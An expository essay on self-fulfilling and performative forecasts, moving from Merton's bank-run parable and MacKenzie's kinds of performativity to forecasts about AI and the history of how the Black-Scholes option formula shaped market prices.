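# The performativity of trusted models and AI forecasts

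## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with the story of an imaginary bank. Economists and sociologists have since adopted a broader word, "performative", for any forecast or model whose use changes the thing it describes, and have sorted such cases into several kinds. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because investors and governments plan around forecasts of what AI will do, and many organisations now let AI systems make forecasts for them.

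In Merton's story, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is in good health. One Wednesday its president, Cartwright Millingville, notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, though they are not usually paid until Saturday. They have come to withdraw their savings because they heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. The queue frightens other depositors, who join it, and within two days the bank has failed. If nobody had believed the rumour, the bank would have gone on for years. Yet whoever started it can now point to the failure as proof, a result Merton called a "reign of error".

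A sound bank can fail this way because it keeps only part of its deposits as cash and lends out the rest. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) gives a simple model of this. A bank owes its depositors D, holds cash C and has made loans L, and each dollar of loans will eventually pay back θ dollars. If the depositors wait, the bank can repay them all as long as θ is at least (D − C)/L. If they all try to withdraw at once, the cash runs out, the bank closes, and a receiver who has to sell the loans early loses a share ρ of their value. Depositors then get everything back only if θ reaches the higher threshold of (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L).

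Suppose a bank has deposits of 100, cash of 20 and loans of 100, and a forced closure would destroy a fifth of the loans' value. If the loans will pay less than 0.8 on the dollar, the bank fails whatever anyone believes. If they will pay more than 1.0, even a closed bank could pay everybody, so nobody has a reason to run. The rumour can be self-fulfilling only between these two bars. At 0.9, for example, the bank has 110 to meet its debts of 100 if everyone waits, but only 92 if everyone runs. A depositor who expects the others to wait should wait, and one who expects them to run should run, so either expectation comes true.

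The parable does not show how often real banks sat in that middle range, and historically banks fared better than it suggests. Correia and colleagues used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Banks survived these runs more often than they failed. The researchers also identified 53 runs set off by misinformation or confusion, the closest real counterparts to Millingville's. Only 11% of these, or about six, led to failure, and the banks that failed were already weak or fraudulent. Strong banks survived by borrowing from other banks, raising new capital, or closing temporarily while examiners inspected their books. Six failures are too few to give a reliable rate, but the finding suggests that a false belief can easily start a run and is much less likely to make a healthy bank fail.

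Changing people's reasons for acting on a belief can also stop it from fulfilling itself. Depositors who will get their money back even if their bank fails have little reason to act on a rumour that it will. Merton noted that American bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 and 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance. Insurance does not explain the whole drop, since other banking laws were introduced at the same time and the Depression had already closed thousands of weak banks.

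An eclipse happens on the same date whether or not people believe the forecast. A flood warning, however, can prevent the flood it forecasts. If engineers warn that a river will flood a town on Friday, and the townspeople spend the week raising the levee, the town stays dry. The warning was sound when the engineers gave it, but it turned out wrong because people acted on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low.

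A forecast is a stated expectation about an outcome, given as a number, a probability or a scenario. A model is a simplified, usually mathematical, representation that yields prices, forecasts or classifications. Reliance means that an institution acts on a forecast or model, or builds it into rules, contracts or software. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a study of how financial theory affected markets, MacKenzie (2006) points out that a model built into an algorithm or routine can have effects even when the people using it doubt it or do not know it is there.

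A self-confirming forecast comes true, at least in part, because people acted on it, while a self-defeating forecast fails because people acted on it. The words "at least in part" make the first definition wider than Merton's, which required the belief to be false at the start. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, give a good reason for dropping that requirement. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to succeed and so sets harder work, and the pupil succeeds. The pupil might have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway, but the forecast still caused this success, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another.

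### Two meanings of "AI forecast"

"AI forecast" can mean a forecast about AI, such as the year AI will match human researchers, the number of jobs it will replace or the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. It can also mean a forecast that an AI system produces on any subject, such as tomorrow's traffic or a borrower's chance of default.

Forecasts about AI change what they forecast mainly by persuading people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of attempts to predict when AI will equal people across most kinds of intellectual work, says that optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent and signaling urgency to regulators, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. It cites as a precedent Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every couple of years. Gordon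 Moore said the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers all knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the predicted pace. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults many scenarios of AI catastrophe for leaving out how people will interpret AI and therefore respond to it.

Forecasts made by AI systems can change the outcomes they predict without persuading anyone. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter their own targets, gives the example of a navigation system that names the fastest route and sends so many drivers down it that it jams. A low credit score can instead help bring about the default it predicts, because lenders charge the person more and the extra cost makes default more likely. The usual methods for building such systems don't account for either effect. According to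 *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), supervised machine learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, assumes that the data come from a fixed source that predictions cannot change.

The effects of forecasts made by AI can be easier to measure than the effects of forecasts about AI. A navigation system makes millions of forecasts, so an engineer can withhold some and compare the results. That comparison isn't possible for the first arrival of human-level AI, which will happen only once. Some forecasts are both by AI and about it, as when an AI system predicts when human-level AI will arrive, and an investor can act on that prediction.

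### The argument in five premises

The worry about both kinds of forecast is that they could look reliable for years because institutions were acting on them, and then fail all at once when a great deal depended on them. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Institutions come to act on the forecast.
2. Acting on it changes the outcome.
3. The change moves the outcome towards the forecast.
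4. People read the match as accuracy and rely on the forecast more.
5. The deeper reliance makes the match fragile, so that it ends abruptly.

The conclusion follows only if all five conditions hold for the same forecast, and any of them can fail. King and Mertens illustrate this with a thought experiment. A city's police get software that forecasts where crime will be high each day, but a bug makes its forecasts nearly random. One captain sends extra patrols to the listed streets. Officers there record more crime as a result, the forecasts seem to come true, and the captain's trust in the software grows. In another precinct, the captain uses the list only to share out the hard postings, rotating different officers through the listed streets without changing the number of patrols. This captain relies on the forecasts without affecting the outcome, and the mismatch between forecasts and records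 soon reveals the bug. A captain who wants to spare officers stress might instead keep them off the listed streets. Recorded crime there would then fall, making the forecasts self-defeating.

The claim that institutions act on a forecast is the easiest of the five to check. Budgets, regulations, contracts and source code record such use, and the people who wrote them can describe it. MacKenzie holds that it can be observed directly, at least in principle, but advises looking at procedures and devices as well as at what people say. People's statements can overstate or understate a forecast's influence. A minister may quote a forecast of AI progress to defend a budget that the cabinet had already settled, and a bank may run a scoring system that its directors have never discussed.

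Showing that the action changed the outcome requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the action. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks whether things would have turned out differently if people had believed something else. Experiments answer this most cleanly. Psychologists have told teachers that certain pupils, whose names they had picked at random, were about to flourish. When the researchers did this at the start of the school year, 63% of the chosen pupils later scored above the median of the other pupils on an IQ test, a real but modest effect. No one can run such an experiment on the arrival of human-level AI, so the evidence has to come from comparing firms, countries or periods that relied on a forecast to different degrees. These will usually differ in other ways too, and MacKenzie concedes that judging such cases often involves some conjecture.

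To test whether relying on a forecast moves the outcome towards it, researchers need to compare the gap between forecast and outcome with and without that reliance. A good track record is not enough, because the forecast may simply have been right. Biggs reports that teachers' expectations in ordinary schools usually agree with pupils' earlier test scores. Most of the expectations that come true would therefore probably have done so anyway.

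A forecast stated as a probability is self-fulfilling if it moves the true chance of the event closer to the stated one. Making the event likelier is not enough, although *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site where people often debate AI, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy that way. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a certain AI system will exist within three years, and investors decide that 10% is worth a gamble. If their spending raises the true chance to 30%, the event has become likelier but the forecast has become less accurate.

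To show that people misread a match between forecast and outcome, a study would need to find that their trust rose after each apparent success and that they did not see their own part in it. King and Mertens call this problem "errors without error signals", because a forecast that makes itself come true gives nobody a reason to look for a mistake. If the outcomes go back into the system as new data, the error also shapes later forecasts.

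People can also take part in a self-confirming pattern knowingly. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, and Biggs remarks that they know this is the reason, since they switch sides on arriving in France. He suggests asking whether the outcome would change if someone explained the real sequence of causes to everyone involved. Depositors in a bank run might go home if they learned that their own panic was the only danger, but drivers would carry on as before. Moore's law looks closer to the drivers' case, because chipmakers knew they were trying to match its prediction.

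Driving on the left is also a reason for caution about the last premise, since the convention confirms itself every day and shows no sign of collapse. Evidence of fragility has to show what the reliance used up or concealed, and that this caused the collapse. Biggs describes a clear case. In Boston in 1920, Charles Ponzi promised investors a 50% return in 45 days and paid the early ones with later investors' money. Each payment seemed to confirm the promise. The sums coming in quadrupled each month, and in July about twenty thousand people invested. The scheme needed ever more newcomers to pay earlier investors, so its success brought the end closer. Even so, it collapsed only after the authorities had started to investigate and a newspaper had uncovered Ponzi's earlier arrest for fraud, and it would probably have lasted longer otherwise. The arithmetic made collapse certain, but the date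 depended on outside events, which is one reason the timing of such sudden failures is so hard to predict.

Ponzi was a swindler, but AI forecasters mostly believe what they publish. The closest precedent for an honest model that may have followed the same course is the formula options traders used in the years before the stock market crash of October 1987.

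## Four senses of performativity

Sociologists treat the options formula as the leading example of a "performative" model, a term they took from the philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin used it for utterances that perform an action instead of reporting one. Someone who says "I apologize" is apologizing, not describing an apology. Other examples are "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" and "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth", said by the right person while smashing a bottle against the bow. Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can misfire, as when nobody accepts the bet or the speaker has no authority to name the ship.

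Austin found it hard to distinguish these sentences from plain statements, because stating something is also an act. In a 1958 note he wondered whether all utterances would turn out to be performative. He therefore separated what people do *in* saying something from what they bring about *by* saying it. Someone who shouts "It is going to charge" may be warning a companion, which Austin called an illocutionary act, and may also frighten the companion into running, which he called a perlocutionary act. The warning depends on shared conventions about what words count as, while the fright is an ordinary effect of the shout and might not follow.

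In 1998 the sociologist Michel Callon extended the idea from single sentences to a whole discipline. He wrote in the introduction to *The Laws of the Markets* that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used "economics" broadly, to include the work of anyone who analyses or equips markets, academic or not. MacKenzie gives an example from Chile. Between 1955 and 1964 Milton Friedman and other economists at the University of Chicago trained a group of Chilean economists, who later tried to rebuild their country's economy on the free-market lines they had studied, especially under General Pinochet.

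Callon's sweeping claim leaves open whether using a theory changes the economy, and whether any change makes the economy more like the theory.

### MacKenzie's classification

MacKenzie separates these possibilities with four definitions, which he wrote for economics but which also work for forecasts:

- Generic performativity: people who take part in a process, or regulate it, use a model, theory, procedure or set of data that describes it.
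- Effective performativity: that use makes a difference to the process.
- Barnesian performativity: that use makes the process more like the model's depiction of it.
- Counterperformativity: that use makes the process less like the model's depiction of it.

Every case of effective performativity is also a case of generic performativity. An effective case can be Barnesian or counterperformative, but not both. It can also be neither, because people can use a model in ways that alter a process without making the model more or less accurate. MacKenzie did not estimate how common each kind is.

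The American auctions of radio spectrum may be a purely generic case. Economists celebrated them as a triumph for game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, but Mirowski and Nik-Khah in effect suggested that the outcomes would have been much the same without the theory. Index funds, which buy the shares in a market index, are a Barnesian case. The capital asset pricing model, a theory of share prices, predicts that all investors will hold the same mix of risky assets, namely the whole market. The prediction was plainly false, and it troubled William Sharpe, who had developed the model. Financial economists' work then inspired the first index funds in the early 1970s, and as the funds grew popular the prediction became, in MacKenzie's phrase, "less untrue".

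The right label depends on which claim is in question. Researchers who tested the hypothesis that share prices already reflect all available information found some patterns that contradicted it. Investors traded on these patterns, and their trading often seems to have shrunk or removed them. Where it did, the trading was counterperformative for the reported patterns and Barnesian for the hypothesis.

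The name "Barnesian" comes from the sociologist Barry Barnes, who held that much of social life consists of practices that validate themselves. Robin Hood is an outlaw if an absolute monarch declares him one, and a person is a leader if followers regard them as one. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor 2016) explains that a metal disc is a coin because people treat it as one, and each of them does so because the others do. No further fact about the disc makes this treatment correct, but a lack of coins can still leave someone hungry.

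Like King and Mertens, Barnes saw no reason to limit self-fulfilling prophecies to false beliefs. Even a sound bank depends on its depositors believing it is sound, unless a forced sale of its loans would raise enough to cover its debts. Most things people forecast, like the bank's soundness, depend partly on what people believe and partly on other facts.

MacKenzie gives three reasons for not calling all this self-fulfilling prophecy. One is that the striking cases belong to a wider and more ordinary process, in which economics becomes part of the equipment of markets. The most important is that "prophecy" suggests a belief in people's heads, which leaves out models built into software and routines. Suppose an exchange's computer uses an option formula to calculate how much cash each trader must deposit. A trader who thinks the formula is wrong still has to find the cash, and may have to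 sell something to raise it. Even if the trader persuades others that the formula is wrong, the required deposit stays the same until somebody rewrites the software.

MacKenzie's remaining reason is that Merton's phrase, "self-fulfilling prophecy", implies an error, or at least an arbitrary belief. Almost any frightening rumour could have started the run on Millingville's bank, but MacKenzie denies that almost any formula could have brought option prices into line with it.

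### Why a badly wrong formula would not have lasted

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price on or before a given date. In 1973, the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (a son of the sociologist) published their theory of what such an option should cost. They find a portfolio of simpler assets that, with constant adjustment, pays exactly what the option pays, so the option should cost the same as the portfolio.

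A toy market shows the reasoning. A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 next month, and anyone can borrow or lend without interest. An option to buy the share for $100 next month will be worth $20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can get the same result by buying half a share for $50, using $10 of their own money and $40 of borrowed money. If the share rises, the half share is worth $60, which leaves $20 after the trader repays the loan. If it falls, the half share is worth $40, which is just enough to repay the loan. The option should therefore cost $10, the same amount the trader put in.

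MacKenzie asks what would have happened if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that nobody noticed, so that their formula gave half or double the right price. In the toy market, traders who trusted the halved formula would sell options for $5. A sharper trader could buy one, borrow half a share and sell it for $50, and lend out $40 of the proceeds, leaving $5. Next month the option and the repaid loan together bring in exactly enough to buy back the half share, whichever way the price has gone, so the $5 is riskless profit. If the formula gave $20, the sharper trader would sell options instead, buy the package for $10 and keep the other $10. Traders call such riskless or nearly riskless profit arbitrage. As more people pursued it, they would push the option's price back towards $10, and those who stuck to the faulty formula would keep losing money, so prices might have matched the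 formula for a while, but not for long.

The protection is weaker than in this example, because the right price depends on how far the share will move. If it could go only to $110 or $90, the right price would be $5, so someone who saw options selling for $5 might conclude that traders expected a quiet month. Nobody can observe the size of future swings, so a modest pricing error could pass for a difference of opinion about them, and sellers might not discover it until the share moved sharply. A forecast of the date by which AI will automate research has even less protection, since no trader can assemble a package of other assets that pays out exactly when that date arrives.

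The sociologist Kieran Healy, in a 2006 essay on MacKenzie's book, thinks MacKenzie makes too little of his own example. Powerful backers and eager traders could have promoted a faulty formula just as hard, but it would still have lost them money. Healy concludes that the real formula must have succeeded partly because it was a discovery about how to price options under the rules of those markets. He compares it to a winning trick in a game. The trick was there to be found, but once everyone knows it, they can no longer play as they used to. On this view, a model can be right when it is introduced and still change what it describes.

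### Objections from Mäki and Ortmann

The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2013) argues in *Performativity* that none of MacKenzie's kinds is performativity as Austin meant it. Saying "I apologize" in the right circumstances constitutes an apology, and nothing more has to happen. Writing down an option formula does not constitute a market, because traders still have to learn the formula, calculate with it, persuade colleagues and place orders, and these steps are causal. Mäki also points out that a promise to pay 100 euros is a promise of the full sum, whereas a market counts as Barnesian if it merely becomes more like the model. He adds that by MacKenzie's standards physics would "perform" bridges, since engineers use it and it makes a difference. He worries that the loose usage hides the links that really are Austinian, such as a trader making a contract by saying "done".

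MacKenzie first called his strongest kind "Austinian", then renamed it to show that he had sociology in mind, not linguistics. Mäki answers that only the name changed. *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Jakob Ortmann forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, offers a better defence of MacKenzie's use of the word. It notes that Austin ended by treating plain statements as acts too, and that he counted effects such as persuading or frightening among the things people do with words. Austin also wrote that such effects must be ruled out if performatives are to stay distinct from statements, which favours Mäki, but he then gave up that distinction, which favours Ortmann. This dispute over the word has no bearing on option prices. The difference between causing and constituting matters more, because a claim that a model changed prices needs evidence of the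 effect, while saying "I apologise" is enough to make an apology.

Ortmann has his own complaint about MacKenzie's scheme, which is that the line between generic and effective performativity is unclear. Traders are part of the market, so if they switch to a new model the market has already changed, if only in what its members do. Every generic case would then be effective as well. MacKenzie's talk of "participants" also fits badly outside the social sciences, since nobody takes part in the life of a distant star. Ortmann proposes three kinds instead, according to how far spreading a claim changes the thing the claim is about:

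- Generic: spreading the claim has some effect on the world. Astronomers who announce that Pluto is not a planet change textbooks but not Pluto.
- Reflexive: spreading the claim changes its own subject in a way that bears on whether the claim is true. An economist who calls a bank unstable may make it so.
- Constitutive: making the claim creates the fact it refers to, as with "I resign".

The reflexive kind covers both Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity, and the constitutive kind gives Mäki's examples a place.

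The overlap between generic and effective performativity is less of a problem than Ortmann suggests. MacKenzie counts performativity as effective only if using the model makes a *significant* difference, and an analyst can name in advance which outcome has to differ. Traders who replace one formula with another immediately change their own routines, but they may not change option prices. If the analyst chose prices as the outcome and they stay the same, the performativity is only generic.

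His question about what a model refers to is harder to answer. The formula can be read as a description of how traders price options, which can become more or less accurate as they adopt the formula. It can also be read as advice about which price is consistent with certain assumptions, and the quality of that advice doesn't depend on what traders do. Ortmann notes that Black and Scholes themselves moved between the two readings. Forecasts about AI can be ambiguous in the same way. "AI will automate most research by 2030" is a claim that extra spending could make true. "If spending doubles every year, AI will automate most research by 2030" is a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if someone takes a named action. A government that doubles its spending every year meets the condition but doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

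### Detecting Barnesian performativity

MacKenzie's test is to compare prices and trading conditions before and after a model comes into wide use. If they have moved towards the model, Barnesian performativity is one possible explanation. Another is that trading became cheaper and computers faster for unrelated reasons, which would make a model that assumes costless trading look more realistic whoever was using it. A third is that the model was right from the start and traders slowly learned to price options properly. In that case, MacKenzie concedes, "Barnesian performativity" would be an empty label for ordinary learning. His main reason for doubting the learning explanation is that option prices moved away from the formula after the 1987 crash, whereas prices that traders had learned to get right should have stayed right.

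A comparison with similar markets that did not use the model would be stronger evidence. Without one, a researcher has to guess what traders would have done without the model. The mathematician Edward Thorp was working independently on option prices to find bargains, so traders might have used another method instead.

Even the fit between model and prices is hard to measure. The financial economist Mark Rubinstein, who ran the most thorough early tests, found that options on Polaroid shares had traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price apparently stayed at $37.50. He had to use averages, and he discarded trades from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day because he considered those prices artificial. MacKenzie finds this sensible, but observes that it relies on a view of how a market naturally behaves. The formula also requires an estimate of how much the share price swings,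 so if the formula gives a wrong price, the error may come from the formula itself or from that estimate.

A theory or forecast can change measurements without changing the thing measured. Before John Dalton published his atomic theory, chemists got inconsistent results when they weighed the proportions in which substances combine. Afterwards they used the theory to adjust their instruments and methods, and their results came to agree with it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Bloor recounts, although the substances were combining just as they always had. A measure of AI progress could similarly drift towards a forecast if the people choosing its tests had the forecast in mind.

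### One forecast, four kinds

Suppose forecasters announce that AI systems will do most of the work of AI research by 2030, and a science ministry that funds such research cites the date in its budget. Because the ministry uses the forecast, this is at least generic performativity. Whether it is anything more depends on what the ministry does and what would have happened without the forecast. In the table, "arrival" is the year AI systems actually start doing most of the work of AI research.

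| What the ministry does | Arrival without the forecast | Arrival with it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the date beside spending it had already fixed | 2031 | 2031 | Generic only |
| Pays for more human reviewers in automated laboratories | 2031 | 2031 | Effective, but neither Barnesian nor counterperformative |
| Buys computing time for research groups | 2034 | 2031 | Barnesian |
| Takes fright and requires a licence for automated research | 2030 | 2031 | Counterperformative |

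The second case is effective because the reviewers change how the research is done, even though the date stays the same. Buying computing time is Barnesian because it cuts the forecast's error from four years to one, although the remaining error means the forecast is not quite self-confirming. The licences make the forecast wrong when it would otherwise have been exactly right.

In all four cases AI takes over most of the work in 2031, a year later than forecast. Someone who knew only the forecast and the result could not tell the cases apart, and nobody can look up the dates in the second column. For options, researchers at least have prices from before and after traders adopted the formula.

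## Option pricing from 1973 to 1987: did the model make itself true?

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern exchange for share options, opened on 26 April 1973, just before Black and Scholes's paper on option pricing was published. At first, prices there were far from those their formula gave. By 1986, prices of options on the stock market index matched the formula to within about 1%, and in 1987 the economist Stephen Ross called option theory the most successful theory "in all of economics". In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the formula succeeded because traders used it to look for bargains and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed.

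### The formula and the flat line

An option is worth what it costs to copy its payoffs. In the earlier example, a $100 share would be worth either $120 or $80 next month, and the copy needed half a share. The fraction depends on how far the share price can move. Suppose the lower price is $90 instead. A call with a strike price of $100, which lets its holder buy the share for $100, will still pay either $20 or nothing. The share's two possible prices are now $30 apart and the option's two payoffs are $20 apart, so the copy needs two-thirds of a share, which costs $66.67. The trader borrows $60, because two-thirds of a share will be worth $60 if the price falls, and puts in the other $6.67. After repaying the loan, the trader has $20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls, so the option should cost $6.67.

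The chance that the share will rise plays no part in this calculation. Someone who thinks that chance is 90% expects the option to pay $18 on average, but has no reason to pay more than $6.67 for it while the copy costs that much. Earlier option formulas required estimates of how much investors expected a share to gain and how much they disliked risk, which were extremely hard to measure.

A real share can end the month at any number of prices, so Black, Scholes and Merton imagined a trader who adjusts the copy continuously as the price moves. The cost of a call is then

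C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years, r the interest rate on a riskless loan and σ the share's volatility, meaning the typical size of its price swings over a year. N(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below x. The first term is the value of the shares in the copy and the second is the loan, like the $66.67 and the $60 in the example. N(d₁), the number of shares, is called the option's delta. For a one-month option to buy a $100 share at $100, with a volatility of 30% and no interest, the delta is 0.52 and the option costs $3.45.

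The argument assumes that the share pays no dividends, that its volatility never changes, and that its price follows a log-normal random walk, so changes in the logarithm of the price follow a bell curve. Holders can use the option only on the day it expires. Anyone can trade at any moment without paying fees or moving the price, borrow any amount at the riskless rate, and sell borrowed shares ("short selling") without a penalty. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie 2003) calls the assumptions about trading "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Brokers charged high commissions, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and people who lent out shares for short selling kept the proceeds of the sale and most or all of the interest.

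Volatility is the one input that a trader can't look up, but the trader can run the formula backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility that would produce it. This is called the implied volatility. Suppose the $100 share has two one-month calls, one with a strike price of $95 that sells for $6.73 and one with a strike of $105 that sells for $1.29. Their implied volatilities are 33% and 27%. Both options are on the same share over the same month, so they should have the same volatility in the model, and if the model is right, at least one of the prices is wrong. If the model held exactly, a graph of implied volatility against strike price would be a flat line. A tilt in that line is called a volatility skew.

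Prices can therefore depart from the model in two ways, and different evidence is relevant to each. The line may not be flat, or it may be flat but at the wrong height, so that every option is overpriced for how much the share price later moves.

### From Black's sheets to market prices

Traders could not work out the formula by hand on a crowded floor, and most found the programmable calculators of the 1970s too slow. MacKenzie's *Is Economics Performative?* describes the paper tables they used instead. Each month Black had a computer print theoretical prices and deltas for every option traded on an American exchange, and he mailed photocopies to subscribers. In 1975 a subscription cost $15 a month for one share with one volatility estimate, and $300 a month for 100 shares with three estimates each. Traders rolled the sheets into tight tubes so that only the rows they needed showed.

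Black had competitors. The 1979 edition of Gary Gastineau's *Stock Options Manual*, a widely used guide for new traders, listed fifteen advisory services. Six gave no option values, five used the Black-Scholes-Merton formula or a variant of it, and four relied mainly on statistical analysis of past prices. Gastineau thought the formula undervalued options and had helped develop his own model, but he kept its details for his clients and recommended Black's sheets to everyone else. MacKenzie thinks the formula won partly because economists supported it, anyone could look it up, and traders found it easy to talk about. Floor staff at the trading firm O'Connor and Associates, for example, would signal that they could buy options on one oil company "on a 15", meaning at an implied volatility of 15%. Colleagues upstairs would compare this with options on another oil company offered at 13 in San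 Francisco.

The practice most likely to have flattened the line was "spreading", for which Black gave his subscribers instructions. Spreaders sold options that looked overpriced by the sheets and bought options on the same share that looked underpriced. If a sheet assumes that the $100 share has a volatility of 30%, it shows $6.44 for the call with the $95 strike and $1.59 for the one with the $105 strike. The first is therefore 29 cents overpriced and the second 30 cents underpriced. Their deltas are 0.74 and 0.30, so if a spreader sells two of the first and buys five of the second, the gains and losses from small movements in the share price roughly cancel. The sales push the first option's price down and the purchases push the second's up, which brings the two implied volatilities closer together. Spreading would therefore have made the line flatter.

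Spreading brings options into line with each other, but it does little to change the general level of prices. Lowering that level took people who were willing to sell options for less than before. Mathew Gladstein, who worked for a securities firm, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the exchange's opening day. He found that calls were selling for perhaps 30–40% more than the formula gave, and telephoned Scholes to say that the model was a joke. Scholes consulted Merton, then called back to say the model was right. Gladstein asked his employers for more money so that he could sell. Sellers who considered the formula's prices too low then had to match them or lose their customers. The formula could therefore affect the prices charged by people who rejected it or had never heard of it; one interviewee told MacKenzie that a colleague was still asking "What's this Black-Scholes?"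 in the early 1980s.

Some traders also had to take notice of the formula because of the firms that guaranteed their trades. A guarantor took on a trader's debts if the trader went bankrupt, and it could use the formula's deltas to reduce dozens of holdings in a share and its options to one figure for the trader's exposure. MacKenzie doubts that guarantors were very strict, since traders could move to a more relaxed firm.

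The formula also helped loosen rules that conflicted with its assumptions. Regulators relaxed Regulation T's borrowing limits for market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the formula's hedge for their options. MacKenzie calls this a "delightfully direct loop of performativity", because people had used the model to make one of its own assumptions true. He says market makers could then borrow the whole cost of these hedges, but *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) describes a cut in the required deposit from 50% to 25%.

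MacKenzie and Millo argue that the other way the model affected the market was by making options trading legitimate. Regulators in the 1960s suspected that options were a form of gambling. Burton Rissman, a former lawyer for the exchange, said the theory shifted the discussion to "efficient pricing" and he never heard the word "gambling" again. Respectability increased trading, which lowered costs and made smaller price discrepancies worth exploiting. Rissman was recalling events some 25 years later and had an interest in the exchange's reputation, so his account is better evidence of how the exchange defended itself than of why regulators changed their minds.

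MacKenzie says most of the changes that moved trading conditions towards the model's assumptions had little directly to do with the model. The New York Stock Exchange had to give up fixed commissions on 1 May 1975 after a long political battle. Pension funds began lending out their shares, which made short selling easier. In 1982 exchanges introduced futures on stock indices, contracts that let a trader in effect buy or short the whole market cheaply and mostly with borrowed money. Better technology and the growing influence of free-market politics accounted for much of the remaining change.

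### How close the prices came

Black and Scholes published the first test of their own formula in 1972. One of Scholes's students had gained access to a broker's diaries covering 1966 to 1969, from the informal New York market where people traded options before there was an exchange. Option sellers got higher prices than the formula gave, and the size of the formula's errors depended on the share's volatility. Black and Scholes noted that trading costs were too high for anyone to profit from these errors.

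Dan Galai, another student of Scholes, then tested prices in Chicago. *Cboe Global Markets*, a magazine article about the exchange's present owner, describes him as the first academic to do so, using data from the exchange's first six months. He found that Chicago prices were initially even further from the formula than New York's had been.

Rubinstein's later test used a record of nearly all the quotations and trades on the Chicago exchange between August 1976 and August 1978. To avoid guessing volatility, he took pairs of options on the same share that expired together but had different strike prices. For each pair he found the single volatility that fitted both prices best, then measured the remaining error. This error was typically about 2%, though sometimes much more. For index options in 1986 the figure was about 1%.

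The tests measured different things, so these results don't necessarily show a steady improvement. Black and Scholes had to estimate each share's volatility, and the estimate could be wrong, while Rubinstein's method checks only whether the line is flat. If traders priced every option on a share with 30% volatility as though the volatility were 45%, the line would be perfectly flat, but someone buying the one-month option at $100 would pay $5.18 instead of $3.45. Rubinstein's records also begin more than three years after the exchange opened, so they can't show how flat the line was before traders had the formula.

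The remaining errors also followed a pattern. Mixon notes that Rubinstein found that the skews of most shares tended to tilt the same way at any one time, and that the direction of the tilt changed over the years. So spreading had not removed every pattern that contradicted the model. A 2% error is still small by social science standards, and it may have been too small to be worth a spreader's trouble.

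### The exchange or the formula

Scott Mixon, an economist at the bank Société Générale, compared the implied volatilities of 17 shares in the 1870s with those of 20 shares whose options were heavily traded in Chicago between 2001 and 2004. He calculated the older volatilities from the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle*, which between January 1873 and June 1875 printed the terms on which New York brokers would sell one-month options on about a dozen shares, mostly in railways. The options always cost $1 a share plus commission, so the brokers varied the strike price.

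He tested seven patterns and found all of them in both periods. Implied volatility was generally higher than the shares' actual volatility, and was higher for shares that swung more. It changed slowly from week to week, tended to rise when a share's price fell, and moved up and down together across different shares. Both periods also had skews, but their direction changed during the 1870s and stayed the same in the later period. Traders had a rough form of hedging long before the formula. In 1902 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares it covered, close to the 0.52 that the formula gives for a one-month option at the current price.

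This evidence makes it hard to believe that traders needed the formula to price options sensibly, but it does not mean that the formula described what they were already doing. In the model, volatility never changes, so it can't rise when a share falls, and there is no skew. Mixon says that the model lacks these patterns, and he rejects the idea that the formula merely wrote down what was already there.

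The general level of option prices did fall. In the 1870s implied volatility averaged 49.7% and actual volatility 24.7%, while in 2001–2004 the averages were 43.1% and 37.8%. To compare the periods at the same actual volatility, Mixon estimated the implied volatility of a share whose actual volatility was 30%, and found that it fell from 54% to 36%. By the formula, the price of a one-month option to buy a $100 share at $100 falls from $6.21 to $4.14. It would be $3.45 if implied and actual volatility were equal. Under a more cautious assumption about how closely the old prices moved together, the 1870s figure was 45%, or $5.18.

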